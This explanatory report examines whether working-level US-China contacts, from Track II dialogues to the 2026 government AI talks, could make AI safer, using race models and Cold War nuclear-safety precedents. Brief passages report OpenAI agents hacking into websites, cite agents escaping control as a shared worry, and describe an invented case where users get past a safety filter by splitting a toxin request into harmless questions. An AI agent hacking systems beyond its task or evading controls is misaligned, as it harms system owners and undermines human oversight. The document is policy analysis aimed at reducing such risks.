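# Can working-level US-China contacts improve AI safety in both countries?

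## What contacts do the two countries have on AI safety?

The United States and China lead the world in developing artificial intelligence (AI), compete hard over it and have no treaty on its dangers, but they do have contacts. American and Chinese scholars have discussed military AI in private since 2019, scientists from both countries have drafted joint warnings since 2023, and the two governments held talks in 2024 and 2026. Some specialists hope that such meetings, especially those below the level of ministers and presidents, could make AI safer in both countries without a binding agreement. Each side would describe the risks it has found and the safety measures it has tried, take home what it learned from the other, and report back on the results. How much of this is possible depends partly on who attends and whom they represent.

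The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, an AFP preview of the November 2026 leaders' meeting, lists worries the two countries share: attacks on infrastructure, help for people who want to build biological weapons, AI agents that escape control, military use and mass surveillance. Agents are programs that carry out tasks online by themselves. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, has acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher cited by AFP, asked how Washington or Beijing would convince the other that no deliberate attack was under way if such agents got into sensitive systems.

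### Tracks, ranks and models

Diplomats sort talks by whom the participants speak for. In Track I talks, officials negotiate on behalf of their governments, as American and Chinese delegations did on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In Track 1.5 talks, officials meet outside experts but attend unofficially, so nothing they say commits their governments. One example is the series of cybersecurity meetings that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, began in 2009 with the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR). Track II talks bring together scholars, retired officers and company researchers, without serving officials, as in the dialogue between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing.

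A working-level contact is a meeting or channel between officials, researchers or company specialists below the rank of minister or head of state. The Geneva meeting was also working-level, because departmental officials led both delegations. A Track I meeting between a treasury secretary and a vice premier is not working-level, even if specialists attend. Rank matters for safety because the people who test AI models, write technical standards or run a company's safety procedures are seldom ministers.

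Much of the talk concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Mythos, from the American company Anthropic, was one in the spring of 2026. On the US side, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent used it as an example of a sudden jump in power, and on the Chinese side, CICIR cited it in an essay on how fast AI was advancing. Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model, such as R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. A mitigation is a measure that lowers a risk from an AI system, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with making a nerve agent. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can remove such a filter, so a mitigation that works for one company's product may do little for another's.

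### Unofficial channels

Brookings and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) began their dialogue in October 2019. Participants are mostly former officials, retired military officers and scholars. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, led the Chinese side in the early years, and John Allen, a retired US Marine general who was then president of Brookings, led the American side. They discussed AI in national security, specifically which targets AI-enabled weapons should never attack, how much human oversight such weapons need, and what international norms might cover them. Participants have also worked on a shared glossary because the two sides often used the same word for different things.

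CISS scholars now also want to discuss the testing of AI models. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation that brings Chinese and foreign researchers together, collected Chinese opinions in May 2026 in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, called a sweeping framework for cooperation unrealistic. She proposed narrower subjects: technical exchanges on evaluating AI safety, joint or parallel scenario exercises, terminology, and a way to communicate about incidents. Her colleague Sun Chenghao would add the loss of control over AI agents, terrorist misuse, deepfakes, and more detailed rules for AI around nuclear weapons. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai would include red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, provided information flows in both directions.

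These are the views of individual scholars, and Concordia AI cautions that they do not represent government policy. Still, Xiao's list comes close to what Bessent announced six months later. Nobody has shown that the list led to the announcement, and the same ideas had circulated in both countries for some time.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety deal with frontier models more directly. Most participants are computer scientists, and some are governance specialists. The conveners include Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, as well as Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua. The group first met in England in October 2023, then in Beijing and Venice in 2024 and in Shanghai in July 2025. In Beijing, the participants signed a list of red lines, including that no AI system should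 copy or improve itself without human approval, or help people design weapons of mass destruction. Most of the best-known signatories work at universities, so they can press developers to respect these limits but do not run the developers' tests.

The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that scientists and policy experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had also met Chinese experts, in Geneva in July and October 2023. The Shaikh Group, a mediation organisation, arranged the meetings with the knowledge of the American, British and Chinese governments. The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua and other state-backed institutions, not from companies.

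Unofficial meetings like these are usually closed, so participants can speak freely but outsiders have little to judge the meetings by. All the meetings described above are working-level, since nobody attends as a serving minister, and none can commit a government.

Outside interest in shaping the official talks has grown since they resumed. In October 2026, Brookings hosted a discussion of how to run them, which China Daily covered in *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

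### Official contacts since 2023

| Date | Contact | Who led or met | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Summit near San Francisco | Biden and Xi | Heads of state |
| May 2024 | Geneva dialogue on AI | Foreign Ministry department; National Security Council and State Department | Working level |
| November 2024 | Summit in Lima | Biden and Xi | Heads of state |
| May 2026 | Summit in Beijing | Trump and Xi | Heads of state |
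| September 2026 | AI dialogue during trade talks in the US | Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng | Ministerial or above |
| September 2026 | Summit in Washington | Trump and Xi | Heads of state |
| 19 November 2026 | Meeting in Shenzhen | Trump and Xi | Heads of state |
| 27 November 2026 (reported date) | Next round of the AI dialogue | Unknown | Unknown; no confirmation that it took place |

The Geneva meeting is the only entry that was clearly working-level. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed to the talks near San Francisco six months earlier. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes the delegations. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, with support from agencies that understand and regulate the technology, including the science and industry ministries and the Cyberspace Administration. The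 White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side and brought officials who specialised in AI safety and critical technologies. The Chinese government thus treated the meeting largely as a way to steady the whole relationship, while the US government treated it as a channel for managing particular risks. Each side used the meeting to raise complaints about the other, and the two governments issued separate accounts instead of a joint statement.

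No second round followed for more than two years. Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but that was a statement by leaders. After Donald Trump returned to office, his administration showed little interest in reviving the dialogue, according to Geopolitechs, and the two governments' dealings over AI centred on US export controls on advanced chips.

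When Trump visited Beijing on 13–15 May 2026, he and Xi agreed to open a government-to-government dialogue on AI, according to China's Foreign Ministry. Its spokesman Guo Jiakun repeated this on 19 May, by which time the White House had made no formal announcement. Trump told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but found it "a little hard" to agree on them with a competitor. Bessent was more definite, telling CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models from non-state actors such as terrorists or criminals. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had spoken more broadly, urging both countries to check the brakes before setting off. Neither government published an agenda, so it was unclear whether the talks would cover only the spread of models to non-state actors or also the safety of the two countries' own systems.

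Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks. They began after about four months, unexpectedly as part of the eighth round of US-China trade consultations, held in the United States in September. China's Commerce Ministry called the session the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two countries had already held AI talks in Geneva, outside that mechanism. The talks also had new leaders. He Lifeng and Bessent chaired the September session together, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("China-US AI dialogue takes the stage"), a report in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, a Bloomberg story, likewise names the two men as the dialogue's founders and Bessent as the lead American official on relations with China.

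This moved the subject above the working level and made economic officials responsible for it. The talks now have more political weight than the Geneva talks had, because both men can take a proposal straight to their presidents. But they are also tied to a negotiation about tariffs and farm goods, in which AI is one item among many. Specialists may well have attended in September, but the published accounts name none.

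Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the state news agency's dispatch on the outcome, lists two agreements: a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. AFP found the White House's description similar, apart from the vocabulary. The two governments use different names for the same talks. The White House announced that Xi had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", or SI, but the Chinese Foreign Ministry continued to call them a "China-US AI Dialogue".

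The two agreements had little substance. Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager consulted by AFP, asked what would count as an incident and who would be at each end of the line. Until the governments answer these questions, nobody can say whether the channel is working-level. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails that might make the United States lose its lead. On 28 September, a foreign journalist asked Guo whether the new mechanism followed American thinking, with its narrow focus on safety and warnings, more than China's. Guo did not address the comparison. According to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026), he replied that the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI and that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States through their dialogue.

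Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue's purpose on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The Treasury released the speech as prepared for delivery, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). Reuters reported the passages on AI in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent said that the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, and for keeping human judgment in command. He also confirmed the plan for a direct line about serious incidents. Of everything the two governments have announced, the exchange on testing comes closest to something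 that could change what developers do, but in November only the American side had said it expected one.

### The Shenzhen understanding on military AI

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at the annual summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. AFP had expected them to bring the incident line closer to operation. On CNBC the next day, Bessent focused instead on military AI, saying that both presidents wanted people to take part in "any military decisions" made by AI and had ruled out autonomous AI for major military actions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which carries Reuters' account of the interview, mentions no progress on testing or the incident line.

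The evidence for the understanding is the account of Bessent, who had travelled with Trump. VOA reported that no written statement from the talks contained it. The Chinese accounts are more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a Xinhua report that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and ensure that it "remains under human control". Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news article, reports that the Chinese Foreign Ministry used similar terms and mentioned no specific limits on military systems. Both governments have therefore endorsed human control of AI in general, but only an American official has said that they agreed on its military use.

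Bessent's wording could also describe two quite different rules. Requiring humans to take part in "any" military decision that AI makes would cover even a drone's choice of target, while requiring it only for "major" actions could let commanders leave a great deal to machines. The Czech article raises the question of whether an officer could approve a whole operation or someone would have to confirm each strike. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the arrangement would operate or how anyone would monitor compliance.

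Military lawyers and engineers are the people to answer such questions, which makes them a matter for working-level contacts, but neither government has announced a meeting to discuss them. Trump's public remarks on regulating AI have been mixed. Fox News reported him as saying that he and Xi both wanted regulations, but at the summit he said he opposed any "globalist regulation" of the technology. He and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

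### The round due in November

There is no confirmation that the November round of the dialogue took place. UDN reported that the two governments had settled on the 27th, eight days after the Shenzhen meeting, and that preparations were going ahead within the trade consultation framework. It cited no official or document for the date. By 4 December, no report that the session had taken place had come to light, nor had a list of participants or a published result.

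The silence may mean that the two sides postponed the session, held it without saying so, or let the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen replace it. Bessent's speech gives the last explanation some support, because he had said that Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article on what the two countries should discuss next, is weak evidence against it. The article appeared on 24 November, five days after the presidents met, and its picture caption still gave November as the date of the next dialogue, but the caption may simply repeat the September announcement.

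UDN also reported that, in the weeks before the meeting's planned date, the American and Chinese teams held several rounds of discussion, some online and some in person, about the agenda, the topics and who should attend. If the newspaper is right, officials below the rank of minister were in touch about AI this autumn, even though their governments published nothing about it. The public record doesn't show whether they also exchanged anything about tests, incidents or safety measures.

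## How could a conversation make AI systems safer?

A conversation makes an AI system safer only if somebody who builds, tests or regulates AI acts differently afterwards. Take an invented case. An American company's safety filter refuses to explain how to make a toxin, but users get the answer by splitting the request into several harmless-looking questions. The company responds by checking whole conversations instead of single questions. If American specialists then raise the matter with Chinese counterparts, the feedback loop has five steps:

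1. Disclosure: the Americans describe the weakness and the fix.
2. Belief: the Chinese specialists understand the account and believe it, perhaps after trying the trick on a Chinese model.
3. Adoption: a Chinese company adds a similar check, or a regulator requires one.
4. Effect: the check works on the Chinese model, and fewer dangerous requests get through.
5. Report: the Chinese side tells the Americans what happened, including that the check also blocked many chemistry students.

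The Americans need the report to learn anything from giving advice. They can use it to see how their check performs on other models and with other users, and to improve their own version. The exchange can just as well start in China.

### Where the loop can break

Disclosure fails when a company or government keeps quiet because a weakness is embarrassing, secret or useful to a rival. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide for organisers of Track II meetings, warns that institutions may not let their people attend if they fear that technical insights will leak. Companies hold much of the knowledge, so Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, wants the US government to work closely with American developers on what to share. There may also be nobody suitable to tell. In Geneva in 2024, American experts outlined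 the greatest shared risks while Chinese diplomats complained about controls on chip exports, according to Chris McGuire's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. McGuire led US policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under Biden, so this is one side's account.

Even a frank disclosure may not convince the listener. Guest and colleagues expected Chinese participants to have closer government ties on average than American ones, which can affect how others interpret what they say. The two countries may also fear different things. In a May 2026 ChinaTalk podcast conversation, *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, suggested that Chinese officials worry less than Americans about terrorists using AI to build weapons, because they do not see their country as a target of foreign terrorist groups. Julian Gewirtz,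 a former White House director for China, disagreed. He thought that the Chinese leadership plans constantly for the worst, and was calm because it assumed that AI adds little to existing capabilities. If he is right, test results showing that a model gives real help to a weapon-maker could change minds in Beijing, whereas Sheehan's view implies that officials might accept the results without finding them urgent.

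Specialists who are convinced may still lack the power to change anything at home. Sheehan said on the podcast that Chinese developers face so many government requirements that they add little voluntary testing for extreme risks, while American developers, who have fewer legal duties, have put much more effort into it. A Chinese company might therefore not use a test until it was included in an official standard, even if an American company's managers could decide to adopt the same test themselves. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says that both governments do not have enough bureaucratic capacity to develop agreements and carry them out, so adoption is uncertain whichever institution is responsible for it.

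A measure can also fail after someone adopts it. For example, users can remove a filter from an open-weight model. Singer points out that models also change after release, because developers update them and users discover new abilities. He describes the tests in both countries as early-stage and largely without common standards, so a company could wrongly believe that a measure works.

Reporting back requires a second meeting, and the Geneva talks went a long time without one. Companies may also prefer to report successes, although failures could be more useful to hear about. In a Brookings commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose a continuing exchange with regular updates, and perhaps a commitment to get in touch between meetings when something urgent happens.

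### An invented calculation

A conversation makes an AI system safer only if several steps succeed, and each uncertain step lowers the overall chance. Suppose, using invented figures, that one side has a 0.8 chance of disclosing a useful measure. If it does, the other side has a 0.6 chance of believing it. If the other side believes it, an institution has a 0.3 chance of adopting the measure, and an adopted measure has a 0.7 chance of working. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, so multiplying them gives the chance of a safer system, which is about 0.1.

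| Change | Calculation | Chance of a safer system |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7 | 0.10 |
| Disclosure becomes certain | 1 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7 | 0.13 |
| An adopted measure always works | 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 1 | 0.14 |
| Belief becomes certain | 0.8 × 1 × 0.3 × 0.7 | 0.17 |
| Adoption doubles | 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.7 | 0.20 |

With these figures, doubling the chance that somebody at home acts would help more than persuading everyone to be perfectly open. Disclosure starts at 0.8 and can rise by only a quarter, while adoption starts at 0.3 and could more than triple. With other figures, a different step could be the weakest. The calculation also assumes that changing one chance leaves the others the same, which may be wrong. If a government discloses more only under pressure, fewer people may believe it.

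Discussing many measures raises the chance that at least one succeeds, though perhaps by less than it seems. If ten measures each had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 65%. But measures are likely to fail together, since a country with no institution able to adopt one will probably not adopt the other nine. Some would also have come into use without any contact, so they shouldn't be counted as benefits of it.

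The report matters for the next round, but it is not in the table because the system is already safer by the time anyone sends one. If news of a success raised belief from 0.6 to 0.8, the chance for the next measure would rise from 0.10 to about 0.13.

### AI safety in parallel

A loop of this kind needs no treaty, and Sheehan (2026) presents this as its main advantage in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*. Under his approach, which he calls "AI safety in parallel", each country would reduce risks because it considers this essential to its own security, whatever the other does. The most important decisions would remain domestic.

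Sheehan sees two aims for these contacts. The first is to make the AI systems built in both countries safer, which lowers the risk of a catastrophe that crosses borders. The second is that each country should know which safety practices the other uses or neglects, so that leaders have less reason to race out of fear.

Each country could learn from the other. American researchers have more experience testing whether a model can discover new pathogens or deliberately evade its operator's control. China has spent four years building a system in which developers register and test their models, and experts from industry, universities and government write technical standards. Sheehan thinks the United States could learn from how this system works, though he does not want it to copy rules that conflict with free speech. He would share technical methods only if they add much more to safety than to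 capability.

Sheehan considers trust between the two powers currently unrealistic, and also unnecessary. If Chinese officials say that they take a risk "very seriously", American officials cannot simply believe them. But a detailed discussion often shows whether the other side has thought hard about the risk. Officials who have supervised tests can explain what the tests measured, what went wrong and what they changed, which is harder to fake than a promise. Sheehan therefore looks for confidence in the other side's understanding of the technology and its risks, not in its intentions. He accepts that understanding does not guarantee action, but combined with an analysis of the other country's interests, it is a clue to what that country might do.

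This argument works best for technical methods. A Chinese company can try an American test on its own model and see whether the test finds anything, whatever the Americans' motives for sharing it. Predicting how a rival will behave is harder, because a government can understand a risk and still accept it to win.

Sheehan also rejects bargaining, in particular any deal in which China does more on safety in exchange for looser US controls on chips. AI safety is a problem that keeps changing, and he argues that progress requires a sustained desire to solve it. A government that tests models only as a favour to another has little reason to make the tests difficult. If Chinese officials want only a bargain, he thinks the United States should walk away. He would treat binding agreements as a bonus, and he concedes that his approach might not be enough, depending on how the technology develops.

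### Exchange or negotiation?

McGuire doubts that the Chinese government has enough interest of its own in safety. Writing before the May 2026 summit, he argued that it worries less about terrorists with dangerous models than about falling further behind the United States, a gap he estimated at eight months. He thinks no effective agreement is possible as long as Beijing hopes to close that gap and does not fear punishment for cheating.

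McGuire would tighten export controls until the American lead grows to 18 or 24 months. China would then have a reason to accept limits on its own AI in return for even modest limits on American systems, and fear of detection would make it more likely to comply. He thinks it would be worse to let China catch up and hope for good faith, or to wait for a shock like the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Within nine months of that crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests.

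MacCarthy and Schonander reply that this objection treats the dialogue as arms control. They want specialists from government agencies to meet often and share methods, with neither side giving anything up in return. Red lines and limits on releasing models might follow once the two sides have a minimum of trust.

MacCarthy and Schonander's reply to McGuire makes the disagreement look larger than it is. They quote his remarks about constraints on both countries' AI as if he wanted the dialogue to pursue them now, but he wrote that Trump's goal in Beijing should be to create the conditions for a later agreement. Both sides want the talks to cover only safety and not negotiate over export controls. They differ over what such talks can achieve in the meantime. McGuire expects them to build relationships without changing the Chinese government's outlook, while MacCarthy and Schonander expect useful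 exchanges of methods right away.

MacCarthy and Schonander see Biden and Xi's 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons as a model. Neither country made its restraint depend on the other's, and the governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. But McGuire thinks nuclear weapons are probably a special case, because he sees no other military capability in which both countries would willingly give up the advantages of AI. If both governments confirmed the Shenzhen understanding on military AI, it would count against his prediction.

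Other commentators also prefer dialogue over bargaining, for different reasons. *AI Dialogue with China*, from R Street, another Washington think tank, favours talks but warns against signing anything, because binding limits can harm the country that honours them and help one that does not. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai says the value of the May summit lies in continued dialogue and a shared understanding of bottom lines rather than quick breakthroughs.

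Exchange seems well suited to measures that put little burden on the adopter, such as a better test or a more reliable filter. McGuire's doubts are stronger when safety requires delay. A country that holds back a powerful model bears all the disadvantages of waiting but shares the benefit with everyone the model might have harmed, including its rival. If each country acted only in its own interest, each would probably wait less than both would like, so they might still need an agreement.

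### Does knowing more about a rival calm the race?

Sheehan's case for mutual awareness starts from the plausible fear that leaders who know nothing about the other country's safeguards will assume it has none and is racing recklessly. Better information should correct them. But *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the earliest mathematical models of an AI race, in which information makes disaster more likely.

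In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each chooses a safety level, s, between 0 for no precautions and 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

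Armstrong and colleagues compared three situations. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

- 0% if neither team knows any capability, including its own.
- 33% if each team knows only its own.
- 42% if both teams know both.

Teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own, have too little to gain from cutting precautions. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak. When all teams' capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races. A team just behind the leader is tempted to cut precautions to overtake it, so the leader cuts its own to stay ahead. The leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity is 1 and the lead is 0.2, the leader takes only a fifth of the possible precautions.

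The exception is that public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and capability matters little compared with risk-taking. With e and μ both at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% if both teams know both capabilities and 78% if each knows only its own. The chance is still lowest, at 50%, if neither team knows even its own capability, but no government can choose to forget what it knows about its own AI industry.

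In this model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. Its decisiveness parameter, m, determines how reliably a small lead in score leads to a win. A team that leads by 0.1 wins 52% of the time when m is 1, 65% when m is 6 and 88% when m is 20.

The conclusion changes when luck also affects who wins. If a small lead has little effect on the outcome, cutting corners gains little, and public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge, because a country that learns it is far behind sees that it cannot win by taking risks and stops trying. If a small lead almost settles the outcome and enmity is high, public knowledge is again more dangerous. In the paper's main example, the switch comes at an m of about 6.

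They illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted of mass-producing long-range missiles, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States raced to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 such missiles and learned that the Soviet Union had four, so accurate information might have prevented the rush. The launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, had the opposite effect because it showed the US government that the Soviet Union had made more progress than expected. President Eisenhower then gave new priority to a delayed American satellite project. These cases make the mechanism easier to picture but do not test it, because nobody measured how decisive either race was.

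Nobody has measured it for AI either. If McGuire's figure of eight months is about right, the two countries are close, and they are certainly rivals. If their leaders also believe that whoever builds the most powerful AI first wins everything, then those are the conditions in which, according to both models, public knowledge of capabilities is most dangerous.

### Capabilities and safety practice

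Neither model settles whether Sheehan is right, because both concern knowledge of capabilities. He wants the two countries to learn about each other's safety practice, including which risks they test for, how they test for them and what they do when an AI system fails a test. In the models, no team sees its rival's precautions before choosing its own. In real meetings, though, knowledge of safety practice overlaps with knowledge of capabilities. A developer who explains how a test caught an AI system designing a pathogen also reveals that a system with that ability exists.

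In later models, rivals can watch each other and respond. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that each decide when to stop developing a risky technology. When the risk is high enough, each firm prefers to stop if the other does. If a firm can see at once that its rival has stopped, it can stop too, so restraint is worth trying. If it finds out late, both may keep developing the technology until disaster strikes.

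The outcome in this model also depends on trust. When each firm thinks its rival is too likely never to stop, both race to disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, faster news about the rival can at first make things worse, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop first. Stopping early becomes stable again only when news travels fast enough.

The same economists reach a more encouraging result in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), where firms can slow down and speed up again. In this model, restraint is easier to sustain when firms can see each other's capabilities, because they can respond to a rival's progress. If capabilities are hidden, a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. Faster progress in safety research also makes restraint easier. Sharing safety methods, which serves Sheehan's first aim of better safety capability, might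 therefore also ease the race between the countries, even if neither learned much about the other. But racing can remain stable even when safety research almost keeps up with development. Both papers model companies and suggest only that the results may also apply to the United States and China.

### What if the other side is careless?

An honest exchange about safety practices will reassure each country only if the other's practices are better than it fears, and they may not be. Sheehan himself said in May that Chinese developers' testing for extreme risks was far below the level in American companies, so an exchange could confirm what American officials suspect. Chinese officials might be equally alarmed by a full account of how OpenAI's agents came to hack into websites.

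Emery-Xu and colleagues considered a race in which one country cares less about disasters than the other. That country takes fewer precautions, and its rival responds by taking fewer too. They assume that autocracies care less than democracies, which is debatable, but the result would hold for any country that cared less.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player forward one and a half steps instead of one and brought a larger immediate reward, but it raised that player's own risk of a setback. The 338 participants were more likely to choose unsafe development just after their opponent had done so. Those who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, though this result was less consistent.

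The evidence is limited. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns in exploratory analysis after the data failed to support the hypotheses they had registered in advance. The setback also hit only the player who took the risks, whereas an AI disaster could harm both countries. Even so, the experiment gives some reason to expect that people who see a rival cut corners will do the same.

How a country should respond depends on why the other is careless. If Chinese developers skip a test because they don't know how to run it, telling them how could fix the problem. At least one Chinese institution seems ready to learn and seems to have something to teach. According to Singer, Shanghai AI Lab has built its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the results resembled his company's.

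More explanation will not help if developers know how to run a test but skip it because it would delay a release, and a rival who finds out has a new reason to hurry. Detailed conversations of the kind Sheehan recommends could at least help show whether a country fails to act on a danger because it lacks information or because it is indifferent. If its specialists can describe the danger precisely, they already have the information.

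## Have exchanges between rivals improved safety before?

Rivals helped each other with safety long before AI. In the 1960s, American officials let the Soviet Union know how they were locking their nuclear weapons. In the 1990s, American and Chinese weapons laboratories worked together on guarding nuclear material, and American aviation officials helped China regulate its airlines. Outsiders can measure the results only for the airlines, because crashes are public.

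### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon. Without the code, neither a thief nor a rebellious officer can set the weapon off. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered such locks for American weapons stationed with NATO forces in Europe.

The US government had a selfish reason to want locks on Soviet weapons too, since an unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans. It shared the principle behind the locks but not their designs. In December 1962 John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon lawyer, described the locks in a public speech on arms control, which Soviet officials could read. An engineer who knew that such a lock existed and roughly what it did could design one, and the speech contained nothing that would help anyone defeat the American codes.

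It is harder to establish what this changed. The Soviet Union did come to use its own locking devices, but its leaders had always tightly controlled nuclear weapons and might have wanted the locks anyway. In terms of the feedback loop, disclosure is certain and adoption is likely, but there is no sign that Soviet engineers told the Americans how well their version worked.

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, compared American dealings with the Soviet Union, China, Pakistan and post-Soviet Russia to explain why some transfers of this kind succeed. He argues that what a transfer requires depends on how complicated the technology is. For a basic lock, sharing the idea can be enough. More advanced safety technology also requires tacit knowledge, which engineers pick up by working together and cannot fully write down. To pass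 it on, specialists have to spend a long time together and discuss matters close to military secrets, so they need to know and trust each other first. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies the same lesson to AI, suggesting that contacts between specialists now may determine whether their governments can cooperate later.

China also asked the United States for help with PALs, the locks on nuclear weapons. Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997, recalls the request in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026). In 1982 Harold Agnew, one of Hecker's predecessors, became the first Westerner to visit China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur, and his hosts made the request to him. The US Department of Energy refused, arguing that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation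 Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought this was short-sighted. The legal argument was also debatable, because the treaty bans helping countries without nuclear weapons to build them, and China had tested its first bomb in 1964.

Twelve years later the Americans were still guessing about Chinese weapons. In a 1994 white paper for the Department of Energy, Hecker and his colleagues judged that China relied more on careful handling than on safe design to keep its warheads safe. The warheads seemed to lack one-point safety, a design property that prevents an accidental explosion at a single point in the conventional charge from causing a significant nuclear blast. Hecker's group thought that China might by then have received help with PALs from Russia.

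Ding's theory fits this history only in part. Agnew's hosts trusted him enough to let him walk their test tunnels and take rock samples home, yet officials in Washington still said no. Cooperation went much further in Russia in the 1990s, but it had other advantages besides trust between scientists. The Soviet collapse had thrown the country's nuclear complex into turmoil, and the US government was alarmed enough to pay for improvements. With so few cases, nobody can separate the effect of trusted experts from the effect of government alarm and funding.

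### What the nuclear laboratories shared

American and Chinese specialists made more progress on a less sensitive subject, tracking nuclear material. After China joined the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1984, American laboratories began training Chinese scientists in safeguards, the measurements and records that show whether material has gone missing. By July 1994, five of them had completed long stays in the United States. Hecker credits this group with laying the foundation of China's safeguards system and setting up material accounting at the country's first two nuclear power plants, Qinshan and Daya Bay.

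American and Chinese weapons laboratories began a formal exchange programme in the mid-1990s. *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998) is an account by the manager of China projects at Sandia, one of the three American laboratories involved. The main Chinese partner was the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs the country's nuclear weapons. No officials took part, but both governments supervised the exchanges closely. Six American departments and agencies sat on an oversight group. Each country paid its own costs, whereas in Russia American money supported the work.

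The largest project was a demonstration near Beijing in the summer of 1998, meant to show Chinese officials and nuclear managers how to protect a room full of nuclear material with a single system of sensors, alarms and accounts. The Chinese side provided the room, the material and the instruments for measuring it, and the Americans provided sensors, a display for alarms and entries, and accounting software. Scientists from both countries had worked side by side beforehand to settle the specifications. Ding considers this sort of contact necessary for anything complicated.

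A workshop in Beijing in August 1997 covered export controls, the rules that keep sensitive equipment away from countries trying to build a bomb. Eighteen Chinese weapons scientists travelled 28 hours to attend. The Americans explained how their laboratories help the government review licences and decide what to control. At the end, a representative of the Chinese academy said it needed a similar role, because "the government has to listen to us." China's cabinet issued new export rules that same week. Those rules were already on their way, so the workshop almost certainly didn't cause them, but it may have helped the scientists who would advise on applying them.

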